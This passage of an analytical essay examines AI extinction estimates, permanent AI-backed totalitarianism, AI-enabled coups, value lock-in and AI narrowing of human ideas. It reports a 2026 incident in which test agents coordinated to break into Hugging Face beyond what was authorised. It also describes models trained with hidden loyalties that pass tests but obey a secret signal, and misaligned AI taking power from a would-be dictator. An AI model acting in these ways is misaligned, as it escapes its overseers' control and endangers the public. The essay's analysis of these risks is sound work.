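- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, on the condition that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

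These people know the technology well, but they gave their estimates during a public alarm, when less worried colleagues had less reason to announce a number. Williams's figure is also a forecast for a world without restraint, so comparing it with an unconditional forecast would exaggerate the disagreement. Together, the estimates are good reason to take the risk seriously, but whether such uncertain probabilities can guide policy is a separate question.

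### The evidence of 2026

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Insider.gr reports that OpenAI and METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, later described how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

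The incidents weaken part of Hanson's case. He wrote in 2023 that people monitor and test AI agents so often and so closely that a murderous turn would be a sudden, radical change. We now know that large numbers of agents can act together, well outside what their developers authorised, before anyone notices.

They are much weaker evidence that AI systems want to take over the world. The agents broke into a company, and people found out, investigated and published what had gone wrong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was open to slowing down, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower development and outside evaluators. So far this is ordinary trial and error. People worry that a more capable group of agents might not leave time for an investigation.

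Developers have generally rated the danger from their existing models as low. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic judged that there was a very low, though not completely negligible, risk of its models taking misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. OpenAI says that Astra, released in September 2026, is safer than its predecessors. But an analyst at Bloomberg Economics noted that Astra may also be less transparent, which would make OpenAI's claim harder for outsiders to check.

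A company that rates its own product has an interest in the result. But low ratings for present models can be correct even if the long-term risk is high, because they cover particular systems under particular safeguards. Hubinger can therefore work for a company that calls its current risk very low and fear extinction within ten years without contradicting himself. The ratings are good evidence against an imminent takeover only if the tests would reveal a system that was able and inclined to attempt one, and the July break-in happened during a test.

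Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers could want that because of jobs, cyberattacks or the concentration of power, so the result is better evidence of unease than of the odds of extinction.

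## Could AI make a totalitarian regime permanent?

Under a totalitarian government people survive, but they have very little room to try things, criticise the results or change course. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan explains that ordinary dictators mostly want obedience, while totalitarian governments in countries such as Russia, Germany and China tried to turn people with normal selfish concerns into willing servants. These governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, yet Caplan thinks they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. A regime that cared only about staying in power could therefore be much less bloody than Stalin's and still end people's ability to change course.

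No totalitarian government has ever ruled the world, and the best-known ones did not last. To make one permanent, AI would have to remove the pressures that ended the others.

### Why earlier regimes ended

Caplan published extracts on Econlib, an economics site, while he was writing the chapter (2005). Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Caplan asks whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or by luck. If it was luck, later rulers could study the failures and avoid them.

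Of these three regimes, only Germany's fell to an invasion. The other two changed after a leader died and people with different views took over, which is why Caplan treats succession as the key to a long-lived regime. Succession is hard to manage while freer countries exist. A regime has to let some of its most promising people read foreign research, negotiate abroad and see how others live, or it will fall dangerously behind those countries. Those people may become disillusioned, and one of them may be the next leader.

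In a podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Economist Bryan Caplan thinks education is mostly pointless showing off*), Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes are usually uncreative, so other countries grow richer and gain a military advantage while life under the regime stays bad. But he thought the main problem for these regimes in practice was their leaders' morale. In his view, Soviet leaders lost faith in their own system partly because they could see a better one, and the Soviet Union could have carried on if they had not.

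That may give the West too much credit. In a discussion on Econlib, one contributor called growing knowledge of the West a minor factor next to Nikita Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin's crimes and the return of many former Gulag prisoners to the Party. If leaders lose faith because of what their predecessors did, they could lose it even in a world with no free countries left. North Korea fits neither explanation well, since the Kim family has ruled for more than 75 years beside a much richer South Korea and has twice passed power from father to son.

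In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan quoted the chapter's estimate of a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admitted that the figure involved guesswork. His concern depends on both a technology that solves the succession problem and a move towards world government, which would remove the freer countries. He added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

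### How AI could remove these pressures

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* builds partly on Caplan's account. It considers four things that have destabilised governments: foreign intervention, ageing, technological change and rebellion.

Foreign intervention can mean conquest, as when Spanish invaders and their native allies ended the Aztec empire about a century after it was founded. It can also be indirect. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. According to the paper, neither kind would be a threat in a world under one government. World government has only recently become technologically feasible, so its absence to date is weak evidence that it will never exist.

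But AI alone would not create a world government. A regime would have to take over an existing international body or get far enough ahead of its rivals to dominate them. The careers charity 80,000 Hours considers both routes in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. A state with much better AI might conquer other countries, or just threaten them until they gave in. Past powers fell far short of ruling the world. The Mongols controlled about 20% of the world's land, the British Empire about 25%, and communist governments together ruled about a third of the world's people in the mid-1980s. Those governments did not act as one power, and China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969.

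William MacAskill describes another possibility in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. If new weapons made defence much easier than attack, a regime could hold its territory indefinitely without conquering anyone. That would protect it from invasion, though its leaders could still see that people abroad lived better.

Some rulers have already tried to extend their lives. Kim Il-Sung, North Korea's founder, spent public money on longevity research and had blood transfusions from young Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev, the former president of Kazakhstan, spent millions on life extension, which reportedly produced a yogurt drink. AI might speed up medicine enough for future rulers to do better. A ruler could also leave power to software, which does not age and can exist in many copies. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind or training an AI to imitate his personality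 closely. Copies of him could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, with no need for an heir. A regime would still have to keep such copies from changing their values over thousands of years.

Technological change has undermined old orders in ways that their rulers could hardly have foreseen. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that this disruption would stop once people had invented every major technology. It could stop much sooner if one coalition had as many loyal AI systems as it wanted and was so far ahead that no invention could let a rival overtake it. A worried regime could also ban research outside its control, which would put it at a serious disadvantage only if it had strong rivals abroad. A dynamist should find this especially troubling, because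 such a regime could see any independent experiment as a threat.

Some rebellions succeed because the army or police join in or stand aside. In Romania in December 1989, for example, the army changed sides and Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power the same day. Other rebellions succeed even though the regime's supporters fight for it. Replacing soldiers with loyal AI systems would rule out the first kind of success, and a large enough gap in power between the regime and the population would rule out the second.

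MacAskill thinks a dictatorship might not need to watch its citizens. If most of the population were AI systems, the rulers could design them to approve of the regime, and future biotechnology might allow something similar for children. He argues that such a dictatorship need not be totalitarian in the usual sense, because nobody would want to rebel. It would still end an open future, since citizens could notice that things had gone wrong only as far as the designers allowed.

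### Ruling without soldiers and officials

Somebody has to take power before they can keep it. A coup, like the everyday policing of a dictatorship, has so far needed people who might refuse to help. They include the officers who pass on a general's orders and the officials who would have to go along with a president who ignored an election. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could weaken this protection, because AI systems could do the work instead. They name three risk factors:

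- AI systems that are loyal to one leader, rather than to the law or the institution they serve;
- secret loyalties, which somebody builds into AI systems and others cannot detect;
- exclusive access by a few people to AI that is extremely good at things useful in a coup, such as designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers.

Open loyalty to a leader is the simplest case. A head of state could have a robot force built to follow his instructions even when they are illegal. He could justify this by claiming that any other arrangement would be slow and dangerous in a war.

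Secret loyalties would allow somebody without high office to attempt the same thing. A senior person at an AI company could train a model to behave normally in every test but obey him when he gives a particular signal. If the armed forces bought the model and later put it in charge of drones and communications, the government would believe it controlled its own weapons until they stopped obeying. The model could also pass the loyalty on to its successors if it helped to train them.

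With exclusive access to the most advanced AI, a small group at a leading company could have the equivalent of a huge staff of hackers, strategists and weapons designers working in secret, while everyone else was still using weaker systems. The group might not need many human allies to overpower its own government, even if the army didn't use the AI.

All three depend on AI that can replace people over a very wide range of work. Facial recognition can pick someone out of a crowd, but people still have to make the arrest. To do without people completely, a regime would need machines that patrol streets, run power stations, make computer chips and repair one another. Until then, some workers could still hurt it by going on strike. But a plotter does not need full automation to seize power. Replacing the few units most likely to resist on the first night might be enough, even if the new regime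 depended on ordinary workers for years afterwards.

### Holding power for decades and holding it for good

A successful coup is therefore little evidence of how long the winners would rule, and permanent rule would require a far lower risk of collapse than rule for decades. Suppose that a regime has the same chance of falling every year. To have an even chance of lasting thirty years, it must keep that yearly risk to about 2.3%. For a thousand years, the risk must be about 0.07%, and for a million years about 0.00007%. A surveillance system that halved the risk would extend the thirty years only to about sixty. Extending them to a thousand would require cutting the original risk by a factor of about 33.

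The danger need not stay constant, though. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a regime could start with enough stability to last a few decades and use that time to become more stable, until it expected to last for centuries. A tyranny could thus secure itself through the same process that gives humanity a chance of existential security.

A regime also doesn't have to last forever to be an existential catastrophe. An earlier version of 80,000 Hours' profile quotes Toby Ord, who calls a bad regime a "dark age" if humanity has all its chances of success left when the regime ends. In his view, it is an existential catastrophe if the regime closes off almost all of those chances, for example because its collapse is much more likely to lead to extinction than to recovery. A tyranny that ended after 2,000 years could be either, but people who lived and died under it would have had no open future in any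 case.

80,000 Hours breaks the path to stable totalitarianism into three steps, in which a totalitarian regime emerges, dominates all or much of the world, and entrenches itself indefinitely. Its highly simplified calculation puts the overall chance below 1%. Several moderately unlikely steps can easily produce a figure that low, since three steps with a one-in-five chance each give 0.8%. Caplan's estimate of 5% is higher partly because he uses a different definition, which would include a government that fell after 1,500 years, while the 80,000 Hours definition would not.

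### What AI has done for repression so far

Researchers can already measure some effects of facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined what it had done for the authorities in China by matching records of local unrest with police contracts for facial-recognition systems and with the new software that the suppliers registered. The data included 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

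Simply comparing places would have been misleading because police buy more surveillance where they expect trouble. The places with the most AI could therefore also have the most protests, even if the AI worked well. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how much unrest similar weather produced in different prefectures, the local areas in their data. They used weather because it affects whether people protest but officials cannot control it. Similar weather produced less unrest where the police had already built up more AI. AI that other branches of government had bought made no such difference, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or more modern places.

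Unrest also led to more AI purchases, especially in the following quarter, and police agencies bought more high-resolution cameras at the same time. Agencies that had acquired more AI later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is a modest step towards the reduced reliance on officers that a coup plotter would want, though a police force with more analysts still depends on people.

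The contracts also helped the suppliers. Within two years of a first police contract in a place with above-median recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some were for commercial customers. Firms became three times as likely to start exporting, and Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other firms lost out.

This weakens the hope that repressive governments will always fall behind because they are uncreative. But the Chinese firms work in a large market economy, very different from Stalin's Soviet Union, and Beraja and colleagues describe the new products as mostly minor inventions. They also do not think China's stability comes primarily from AI. Their data on unrest come from news reports, so if the same police forces became better at keeping protests out of the news, some of the apparent reduction in unrest would be concealment.

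Even at face value, the study covers only a few years in which an established government kept order, without having to survive a disputed succession or a lost war. Technology can also help rebels. Ord points to the internet and encrypted messages, and thinks the balance could stay as it is or even shift towards freedom, although he sees a credible chance that it will shift towards control.

### The American dispute over surveillance

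Democracies face a version of this problem too. In early 2026, Anthropic fell out with the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, over how the military could use its AI models. Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance, and objected to a supplier setting the limits.

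Dario Amodei answered in a public statement in February that the law had not kept up with the technology. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and each record may reveal little on its own. AI could combine them into a detailed picture of the life of anyone in a whole population. After Anthropic refused to give way, the administration told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

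This shows that an AI company can refuse a government somewhat as an officer can refuse an order, though it doesn't show that anyone was planning a dictatorship. That protection may matter more if there are fewer officers, but it is weak because a government can look for another supplier or build its own models. The drawback is that a company strong enough to veto what an elected government does with its weapons has a lot of unelected power, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count people inside AI companies among the possible plotters.

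### What could still bring such a regime down

Some evidence suggests that ending ageing would do less for dictators than Caplan's emphasis on succession implies. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power in some other way before old age would end their rule.

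That average covers all sorts of dictators, not just totalitarian ones like Stalin and Mao, who both died in office. Sandberg's estimate also assumes that the other dangers stay as they are. A ruler with an 8% chance each year of losing power to a coup, revolt or war, and a 2% chance of dying of old age, would last ten years on average, and a cure for ageing would add only two and a half. If AI first cut the other dangers to 0.5%, he would last 40 years on average, and the same cure would add 160. The estimate is therefore a good reason to doubt that longer lives alone would make tyranny permanent, but a poor guide to what would happen if AI removed several dangers together.

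Rivalry among the powerful may be harder to remove. In lecture notes on dictatorship, Caplan says that very few dictators have ruled alone, though Stalin, the Kims and Hitler in his last years came close. Almost all the others have in practice shared power with people who might stage a coup if ignored. AI might let a ruler do without most of these people, but someone would still have to maintain the AI systems and control who can give them orders. A security chief with the right passwords could be more dangerous than one with a loyal regiment. Even MacAskill's government of Stalins might have this problem, since Stalin had many of his closest colleagues killed and his copies might not trust each other.

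A ruler would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to seize power. The commenter's reasoning is that the plotter has to put the systems in a position to take over, and can't easily use people to monitor them because most people oppose the plot. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went well beyond what their developers had authorised, even though those developers had no reason to hide the systems from their own staff.

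This makes a permanent human dictatorship less likely, but it does little to protect an open future, because the AI could take the power the dictator loses. It would be better if the ruler distrusted his AI systems before they were strong enough to replace him. He would then need human officers to supervise them, and would depend on those officers' loyalty, as dictators always have.

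## Could values be fixed for millions of years?

Value lock-in, in which the values held by all powerful actors become permanent, would not require a dictator. It could come from a treaty, a popular vote or a generation that makes sure its children agree with it. But it is harder to achieve than a long-lived regime. The Catholic Church, for example, has lasted for nearly two thousand years but has changed its position on lending money at interest and on religious freedom. Fixing values for millions of years would require preventing that kind of change, which no institution has ever done.

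### People who could change but never will

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use probability instead, because Ord's wording depends on what somebody is able to do, and ability is hard to define for minds designed to dislike a change. Before a lock-in event, it is notably uncertain how some important feature of the future will turn out, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have any real chance. By "chance" they mean roughly the odds an observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours.

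Suppose the village that votes every spring on whether to keep its old customs uses some future biotechnology to make sure its children love those customs. The children could still drop the customs with a show of hands, so it is odd to say that change is almost impossible, as Ord's wording requires. But everyone will vote to keep the customs every spring, so they are locked in under the probability definition.

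William MacAskill thinks cases like this, where people with power could change their society but won't, are among the main ones that "lock-in" should cover. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he prefers to ask whether an event has effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse. An event can have such effects even if society keeps changing. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might continue to change, but which country had won could still matter for ever.

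Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that the probability definition treats a rash decision to fix today's opinions the same as a society that has thought for centuries and is unlikely to change its mind, but would still listen to a good argument. Someone who cares about an open-ended future needs to tell these apart. She could ask whether the villagers would notice and vote differently if their customs began to hurt people. If so, they can still correct their mistakes, even if they never need to. But the vote would not protect them if they went on loving customs that were killing them.

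### Preserving a goal

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed goal almost perfectly. People have so far relied mainly on writing, which leaves a lot out. For example, we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about gene editing. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind instead, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AGI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders. MacAskill compares consulting such a mind to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, rather than leaving that to the Supreme Court.

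The stored mind then has to survive damage. Suppose each copy of the data has a 1% chance of being corrupted before the next check. With three copies, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.03%, and with five it is about 0.001%. Each extra pair of copies takes the same amount of storage but makes an error many times less likely.

Running a mind is harder than storing it, because one mistake can affect every later step. The institution can do each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. If a calculation takes *w* steps, the number of machines needed for each step grows only in proportion to log *w*, so the total work is about *w* log *w* instead of *w*. A calculation of a trillion steps therefore needs only about twice as many machines per step as a calculation of a million.

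As with Eubanks's hard drives, this works only if the errors are independent. A meteor that destroys a computer destroys every copy inside it. The institution would therefore keep copies all over the world and use the surviving ones to replace any it lost. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

A mind with perfect memory can still change its opinions. An AI system that works in the world has to learn new things, and learning could shift its values if they are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as ours seem to be. Finnveden and colleagues propose checking systems that have learned from experience against restored copies of their original versions.

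Suppose the founders wanted elections to continue forever, and thousands of years later, when people can make digital copies of themselves, the institution has to decide whether each copy gets a vote. It could start several copies of the original mind and explain the situation to each, with the arguments in a different order. If their answers depended on the order, something would have gone wrong. The institution could also give the original mind a short, accurate summary of what its current officials want. If that mind were sure that their wishes broke a rule it never wanted broken, the officials' values would probably have drifted.

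For everyday work, the institution could often reset its AI systems to a thoroughly tested state. Systems that need long experience could work under supervisors with less experience, which have had less opportunity to drift. Random drift would matter little if many systems with slightly different histories voted on each decision.

But testing could miss a disloyal system that behaved well until it saw something its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. To catch it, the testers would have to understand its internal workings, and Finnveden and colleagues think AGI would probably make that much easier.

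Some arguments might change every copy's mind, or leave the copies in permanent disagreement. A cautious enough institution could keep its systems away from those arguments, stop philosophy, or even stop all technological progress. Values that make no sense on reflection could last a very long time if nobody were allowed to reflect on them. This would be a purer form of stasis than any of the regulations Postrel complains about, because the institution would treat the discovery of an error as a malfunction.

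### Enforcing it

A preserved goal has little effect on the rest of the world unless somebody enforces it. The argument therefore assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power and as many loyal AI systems as it wants. This could be a world government, or a body that most of the world's powers agreed to set up and arm. As with an automated dictatorship, people could not stop it by refusing to cooperate. They would have to attack it, and it could watch for attacks.

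In the most extreme version, a separate AI system would watch each person constantly. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, renting eight advanced chips in 2022 cost about $10 an hour and probably provided at least as much computing power as a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. Another such decade would reduce the annual cost to between about $2 trillion and $117 trillion, and a world with AGI might be far richer.

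Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it and from leaving for places it did not control. It could perhaps ignore what people said, since its AI systems would stay loyal anyway.

Natural disasters would probably not end an AI institution either. Ord puts the natural existential risk to humanity at about one in 10,000 per century. If that risk stayed constant, we would have about a 37% chance of surviving it for a million years. An AI institution should do better, because the dust from an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption kills mainly by blocking sunlight and ruining crops, and machines can run on nuclear power.

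All this depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. As the Hugging Face break-in showed, developers can't yet do this reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem, because it would need only human-level systems and, without rivals, could use slow, expensive methods. But it would first have to become dominant, probably while it still had rivals.

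They consider their arguments about storing goals and defending the institution solid, and are less sure about alignment and drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could be stable for millions of years, because it could simply stagnate. Lasting trillions of years would require leaving the solar system, and might bring encounters with aliens or unforeseen physical events. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and that its feasibility deserves a probability of at least 20%. The chance that anybody would build such a society is lower.

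They do give one general reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. A stable state that nobody can leave is an absorbing state, so if there is some chance of entering it each year, the world should eventually end up there. As before, this follows only if the yearly chance doesn't keep falling.

### Mechanisms that need no world government

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops with the ball in one slot. He thinks advanced AI could slow the wheel in several ways, some without a dictator or a world government. For example, two countries could sign a treaty and, after checking each other's military and police AI systems, build it into all of them. Neither country could then easily break the treaty, even if both came to regret it. He and Fin Moorhouse also discuss AI-backed commitments of indefinite length in *Preparing for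 the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

Immortality would remove one of the main ways opinions change. The physicist Max Planck thought science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas. MacAskill suspects morality may work similarly. If so, a cure for ageing would make old moral views last longer, because the people who hold them would go on living.

Designing new minds, whether AI systems or children, could also fix values, even if no one lived forever. A society could then pass on its present moral views without anyone setting out to rule the world. Many parents in 1700 saw nothing wrong with slavery, and with this power they could have designed their children to share that view.

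People might also lock in their own beliefs and values. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would change his mind. Someone else could choose to want to obey a particular teacher and to want to keep that desire. MacAskill thinks ordinary people might feel social pressure to do this, for example to prove that they could never adopt views their community finds disgusting. These changes matter for the long-term future mainly if the people who make them keep power for a very long time.

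New inventions would also stop upsetting the existing order at "technological maturity", when people had discovered nearly everything they could. Before then, better forecasts could help rulers avoid the mistakes that have often led to their losing power. A dynamist will probably doubt that discovery ever ends, especially if she agrees with Paul Romer that the possible combinations of ideas are practically endless. But people could keep creating new recipes and films without inventing anything that changes who is in charge.

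Defence-dominance, where defenders have the advantage over attackers, could fix the distribution of power in space as well as protect a regime on Earth. If settled star systems are nearly impossible to invade, whoever gets them first can keep them. Allocation would favour whoever was richest at the time if the systems were auctioned, or whoever was strongest if there were a race to claim them. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way might take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output, so settlement could begin soon after AI speeds up technological progress.

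This would fix ownership more than values. Societies that couldn't conquer each other might try a thousand different ways of life, which seems fairly dynamist, but nobody outside could help the inhabitants of a star system whose owners had gone badly wrong.

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's possible value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. The figure is his personal judgement, and he does not calculate it from separate probabilities for each mechanism.

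### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the way a regime could gradually secure its power. In his hypothetical example, the leaders of a world government will very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make another twenty very likely, then use the twenty to secure forty more, and so on.

If each period lasts twice as long as the one before, five periods add up to 310 years, ten to 10,230, and seventeen to about 1.3 million. MacAskill doesn't put a number on "very probably", so the table below uses several probabilities. The last row shows a regime that never gets better at holding on to power.

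| Chance of surviving each period | Still in power after 310 years | After 10,230 years | After 1.3 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, periods double | 33% | 11% | 2% |
| 95%, periods double | 77% | 60% | 42% |
| 99%, periods double | 95% | 90% | 84% |
| 95% per decade, no improvement | 20% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

If each period is twice as long as the last, starting with a decade, a regime faces only seventeen chances to fail in a million years, instead of a hundred thousand. It still eventually falls if its chance of surviving each period stays the same. It could last forever only if that chance also keeps rising.

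The example assumes that a regime can use its power now to secure about twice as much power later. The Soviet Communist Party had seventy years to secure the next hundred and forty, but it fell. MacAskill could answer that the party had no AI. He thinks the "point of no return" could come well before anyone has the means to rule for ever. If he is right, people who wait for proof that a regime is permanent will have waited too long.

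His historical example is the American founders, who wrote liberal values into a constitution that still influences the country. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and built those values into AI systems, the founders might have shaped the very distant future. But the original Constitution also protected slavery, and it took a civil war and an amendment to abolish it. The document has lasted partly because people could change it, so it is better evidence that procedures can last than that values can be fixed.

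### Do immortal things keep their values?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Robin Hanson replied to an earlier version of MacAskill's case, from *What We Owe the Future*. He argued that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software never ages, but programmers keep changing it, and it "consistently rots".

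*AGI and Lock-in* has a partial answer. A program rots mainly because the machines and other programs around it change, while a stored copy stays the same. Firms change partly because their founders leave and new people arrive with other ideas. An institution that can restart its founders at will avoids this problem. But it still has to act in a changing world, and Hanson doubts that an AI system's values can be kept separate from everything else it learns. The checks against restored originals are meant to work even if he is right, though nobody has tried them on anything like AGI.

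Hanson's other objection is that stable values matter only if their owner takes over the world. He thought the only scenario that came close to explaining such a takeover was a single AI system rapidly becoming more capable than all of humanity, and he was sceptical of it. He added that even a ruler of the whole Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. MacAskill's later paper answers the takeover objection by adding routes to lock-in that don't require a takeover, such as treaties and defence-dominance. The point about aliens is reasonable, but it still allows values to stay fixed for roughly a billion years.

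Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, relied on lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he called his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and said he was far from confident in his thinking about it. He had no detailed technical report to cite at the time, and although *AGI and Lock-in* has since provided one, it mostly assumes away the difficulty that worried him most.

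Competition between societies could make it difficult to fix values for millions of years. Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most of the things that have kept societies changing, including death, new generations, natural disasters and governments' limited control over events, but it would not obviously stop one society from attacking another. Competition could continue indefinitely, though it might end if the first country with advanced AI pulled far ahead, if the great powers divided up the galaxy, or if space settlements were easy to defend.

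Karnofsky describes a future in which competition makes the outcome predictable. If digital minds could multiply freely, the most aggressive and hardest-working might take over most of the galaxy and do little except gather more resources. Nobody would have planned this, and anyone who stopped would lose out to those who continued. Competition would go on, but people would have lost the power to change course. Karnofsky uses "dynamism" to mean the opposite of lock-in, and thinks a future with real freedom might need deliberate protection from unlimited competition as well as from governments.

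There may also be less to lock in than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues allow that most people might reach similar moral conclusions if they thought for long enough. Institutions that took philosophy seriously would then end up with much the same values whatever values they started with, and only those that refused to think about it could keep different ones. Finnveden and colleagues also accept that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution that its founders could not change later.

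If thoughtful people do converge, accidental value lock-in becomes less likely and less worrying. But convergence would not help if a group that refused to reflect gained power before it happened. A society would also have to stay open long enough for people to converge.

### Narrowing that nobody plans

People's ideas might also become less varied without anyone trying to lock them in. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from what people write. People then pick up some ideas from what the models write, and the next models learn from what those people write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could eventually lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs.

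Suppose many people tell a chatbot that a new diet works. Its developers train it on those conversations, and it then tells the same people that the diet works. If they take this as an independent opinion, they count their own view twice. They become more confident and tell the chatbot so, and the process repeats.

Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this, with one AI system and *N* − 1 users who each keep gathering their own evidence about an unknown number. The AI gives each user's view a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's view a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is no more than 1, everyone eventually finds the right answer. If it is more than 1, they are certain to settle on a wrong one. With 100 users, this happens whenever both weights are above 0.1. New evidence doesn't prevent the error because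 it accumulates steadily, while the double-counted confidence grows exponentially.

The result assumes that people never learn to distrust the AI. If they later cut their trust enough to keep the product below 1, the same equations imply that their old confidence would fade and new evidence would outweigh it. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as the group gets larger, so a chatbot with a hundred million users does not automatically cross the threshold.

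They then simulated the loop with 100 AI agents, each playing a person with an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum. In every round, the agents consulted an AI "authority" whose views were secretly based on their own. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. The agents had no outside evidence, though, and language models imitating people may be more easily influenced than people are.

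To study real behaviour, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in people's messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. This variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5.

The results were more consistent when Qiu and colleagues looked at dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned suddenly downward at all three dates they could study. They also followed the most active 1% of users individually and analysed that data in six ways. All six analyses pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and neither used their main measure. They say they don't know why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary.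 What people ask a chatbot is also only a rough guide to what they believe.

### How much do language models narrow ideas?

Experiments give better evidence that AI makes people's work more alike. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less varied. Because each writer benefits, writers have little reason to stop using it. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies, which found a small but statistically significant effect of this kind. The effect was weaker in open-ended tasks.

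Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied whether AI also changes what people conclude. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly chose 55 who could use a chatbot. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and only about half used it heavily. People with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

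Their other test avoids this problem. They took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed. They then had models from three companies revise the essays using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' revisions were small and went in various directions, while the models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, regardless of which company made the model. This matters for dynamists because competition between AI companies may add less variety than the number of companies suggests.

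Similarity between texts is difficult to measure, so some findings may not hold up. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) states in its title that one common measure responds first to text length.

None of these studies comes close to showing permanence. They cover a few years at most, and people who write similar essays this year can write different ones next year. Recent models of the process also include ways out:

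- *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes how a population could get stuck relying on AI because its members lose the skills to do without it. If people keep enough practice while using AI, the trap disappears.
- *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) simulates people who judge online claims with help from AI. When everyone saw the same accurate AI's prediction, the group reached the right consensus 85% of the time. When each person got an independent prediction, it did so 99% of the time.
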